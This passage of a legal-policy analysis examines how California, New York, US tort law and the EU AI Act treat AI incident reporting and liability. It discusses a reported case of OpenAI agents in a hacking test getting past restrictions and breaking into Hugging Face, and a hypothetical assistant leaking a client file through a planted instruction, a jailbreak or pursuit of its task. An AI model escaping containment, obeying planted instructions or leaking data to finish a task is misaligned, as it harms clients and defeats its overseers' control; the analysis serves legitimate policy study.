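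### State laws on critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts theft and loss of control under one heading. Developers of frontier models, meaning those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, must report a "critical safety incident", which is any of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or injury;
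- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The developer has 15 days to report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

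California's first category covers both theft and loss of control, so a developer does not have to decide whether a person or the model itself moved the weights. But it applies only when someone is killed or injured, which excludes many serious events. If a thief copied a model and nobody was hurt, the category would not apply, although a signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report the theft.

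The July break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so only the deception category seems relevant. OpenAI's agents got past restrictions, but a lawyer would have to show that they used deception against OpenAI and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI much, because ExploitGym measured hacking rather than deception.

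New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used "safety incident" more broadly. It would have covered a model acting without a user's request, or an escape of its weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The Hugging Face case would have fitted the earlier text more easily, though both versions treat reportable incidents as safety matters.

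### Who is liable when a user bypasses a safeguard?

Reporting laws determine whom a company must inform, but someone may also have to pay for the damage. Qi and colleagues compare two cases under US law, though they caution that liability for AI is unsettled. If a company releases a model with no safeguards and the model's failure causes tangible harm, a court could find the company liable. If the company follows best practice but users deliberately bypass the safeguards and use the model to cause harm, their actions may break the chain of causation between the company and the harm.

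A company facing a claim over a security failure can also point out that there is no agreed method for stopping jailbreaks, which makes it hard for the claimant to show what a reasonable company would have done. Qi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who considers it unclear what reasonable care would require in the operational security of AI.

One objection is that a company should not escape liability for a bypass it could foresee, and American law already has a rule to this effect. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of legal principles that US courts often follow, another person's act, even a crime, does not excuse a negligent party if the likelihood of that act is what made the party negligent. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), for example, a federal appeals court held a landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a shared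 hallway. Earlier crimes in the building had made another attack foreseeable, and the landlord had reduced security.

A developer that offers rewards for jailbreaks can hardly say that it did not expect any, so the objection is convincing on this point. But that does not make the developer liable for every jailbreak, because a claimant also has to show that the developer's precautions were unreasonable, and no guardrails stop every attack. For version (c), a court could ask whether the seller should have required an employee's approval before the assistant sent a confidential file. That is easier to judge than whether the model's training was good enough.

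Calling the user an attacker may help a company in court but add to its reporting duties. If the seller of the office assistant says a malicious user exploited a weakness in its product, the seller strengthens its argument that somebody else caused the harm. But it also comes closer to describing an actively exploited vulnerability, which it would have to report within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act.

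In version (d), the assistant sent the file because of how the developer had trained it and what the company allowed it to do, so no one can argue that a user broke the chain of causation. A legal nonprofit has taken a different approach in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such laws usually concern people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so the court may have to consider whether a company can knowingly do something its employees had not noticed.

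The EU has limited the defence that an attacker caused the harm. Under its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The directive's example is a third party exploiting a cybersecurity weakness. The directive would not help the client whose file leaked, however, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a breach of business confidentiality.

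### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers in increasing order of severity. The office starts by requesting information, and it can fine a company that does not reply or gives misleading answers. It can then evaluate a model itself, and finally demand changes or restrict the model's sale.

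By late August the office had sent its first requests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed this on 29 August. According to the commentary, more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, received a request, which focused on systemic risk.

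In October, Euronews reported that the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient. The requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that "security" included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission was therefore using the word to mean containing a model as well as protecting it.

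In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent its own demands to both companies on 14 October. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the FTC wanted documents about "safety incidents". The FTC protects consumers from harm, so it has a reason to investigate whether a failure is called a safety issue or a security issue.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not found that either had broken the law. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations.

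A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Its headline calls the event an *incident de sécurité*, which could mean either a safety or a security incident. Article 55 would apply in the same way to both, so OpenAI's duty to report depends on how serious the event was.

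### Does the research exemption cover testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu argues that these provisions leave a gap, because an unreleased model can cause serious harm outside the laboratory before the main duties apply.

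Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. A Commission official replied, in effect, that the office would not enforce the rules during testing, but they become enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official counted Hugging Face as such a case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

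The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but not which words in the Act allow it to. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which would help the Commission if an escape counted as such a test. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended to test anything on Hugging Face.

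The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for the test, but the Code treats versions with different safeguards as the same model. Under the Code, signatories should also manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. OpenAI could still argue that this activity was research, and the Code cannot extend the Act.

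The unreleased research model is much harder to bring under EU reporting rules. Constantin (2026) warns in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the rules may not cover this model, although it carried out most of the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office of the incident. If only an internal prototype had escaped, the company might have had no legal duty to report it.

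The Commission may also take an approach that does not depend on when the harm occurred. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This approach would focus on what the companies did before the escape rather than on the escape itself, but the research exemption could still block it.

In California, by contrast, SB 53's duty to report incidents is not limited to models on the market. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. OpenAI could not argue that the model was exempt because it was unreleased, though it could point out that nobody was injured.

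The labels "safety" and "security" hardly matter in this dispute. The question would be whether the model was still in research, regardless of whether the failure came from a mistake, a planted instruction or a misaligned goal. OpenAI's proposal to divide work by a model's stage of development therefore fits the AI Act better than dividing it between safety and security teams.

### Reporting the office assistant's leak

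Suppose a company in the EU uses the office assistant as installed software, and the leaked file contains personal data about the client. In all four versions, the company has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Cyber Resilience Act may add a duty for the manufacturer, depending on the cause. If the assistant ran entirely as an online service, that law might not cover it.

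The AI Act's reporting rules would probably not apply to one leaked file. If the same fault exposed the data of thousands of people, the exposure might count as an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If it did, and the model was one with systemic risk, the Code would require the model's developer to tell the AI Office within 15 days. The California and New York laws would not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the assistant did not deceive its developer.

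| Why the assistant sent the file | Regime | Authority | First deadline | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It made a mistake | GDPR | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Whether the leak puts anyone at risk |
| (b) It followed an instruction in a document | GDPR for the company; Cyber Resilience Act for the manufacturer | Data protection authority; incident response team and ENISA | 72 hours; 24 hours | Whether following planted instructions is a vulnerability in the product |
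| (c) A user talked it past a refusal | GDPR; Cyber Resilience Act if the user was malicious | Data protection authority; incident response team and ENISA | 72 hours; 24 hours | What the user wanted, and whether a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability |
| (d) Sending the file helped it finish a task | GDPR; possibly Cyber Resilience Act, as a severe incident | Data protection authority; incident response team and ENISA | 72 hours; 24 hours | Whether a leak without an attacker is a severe security incident |
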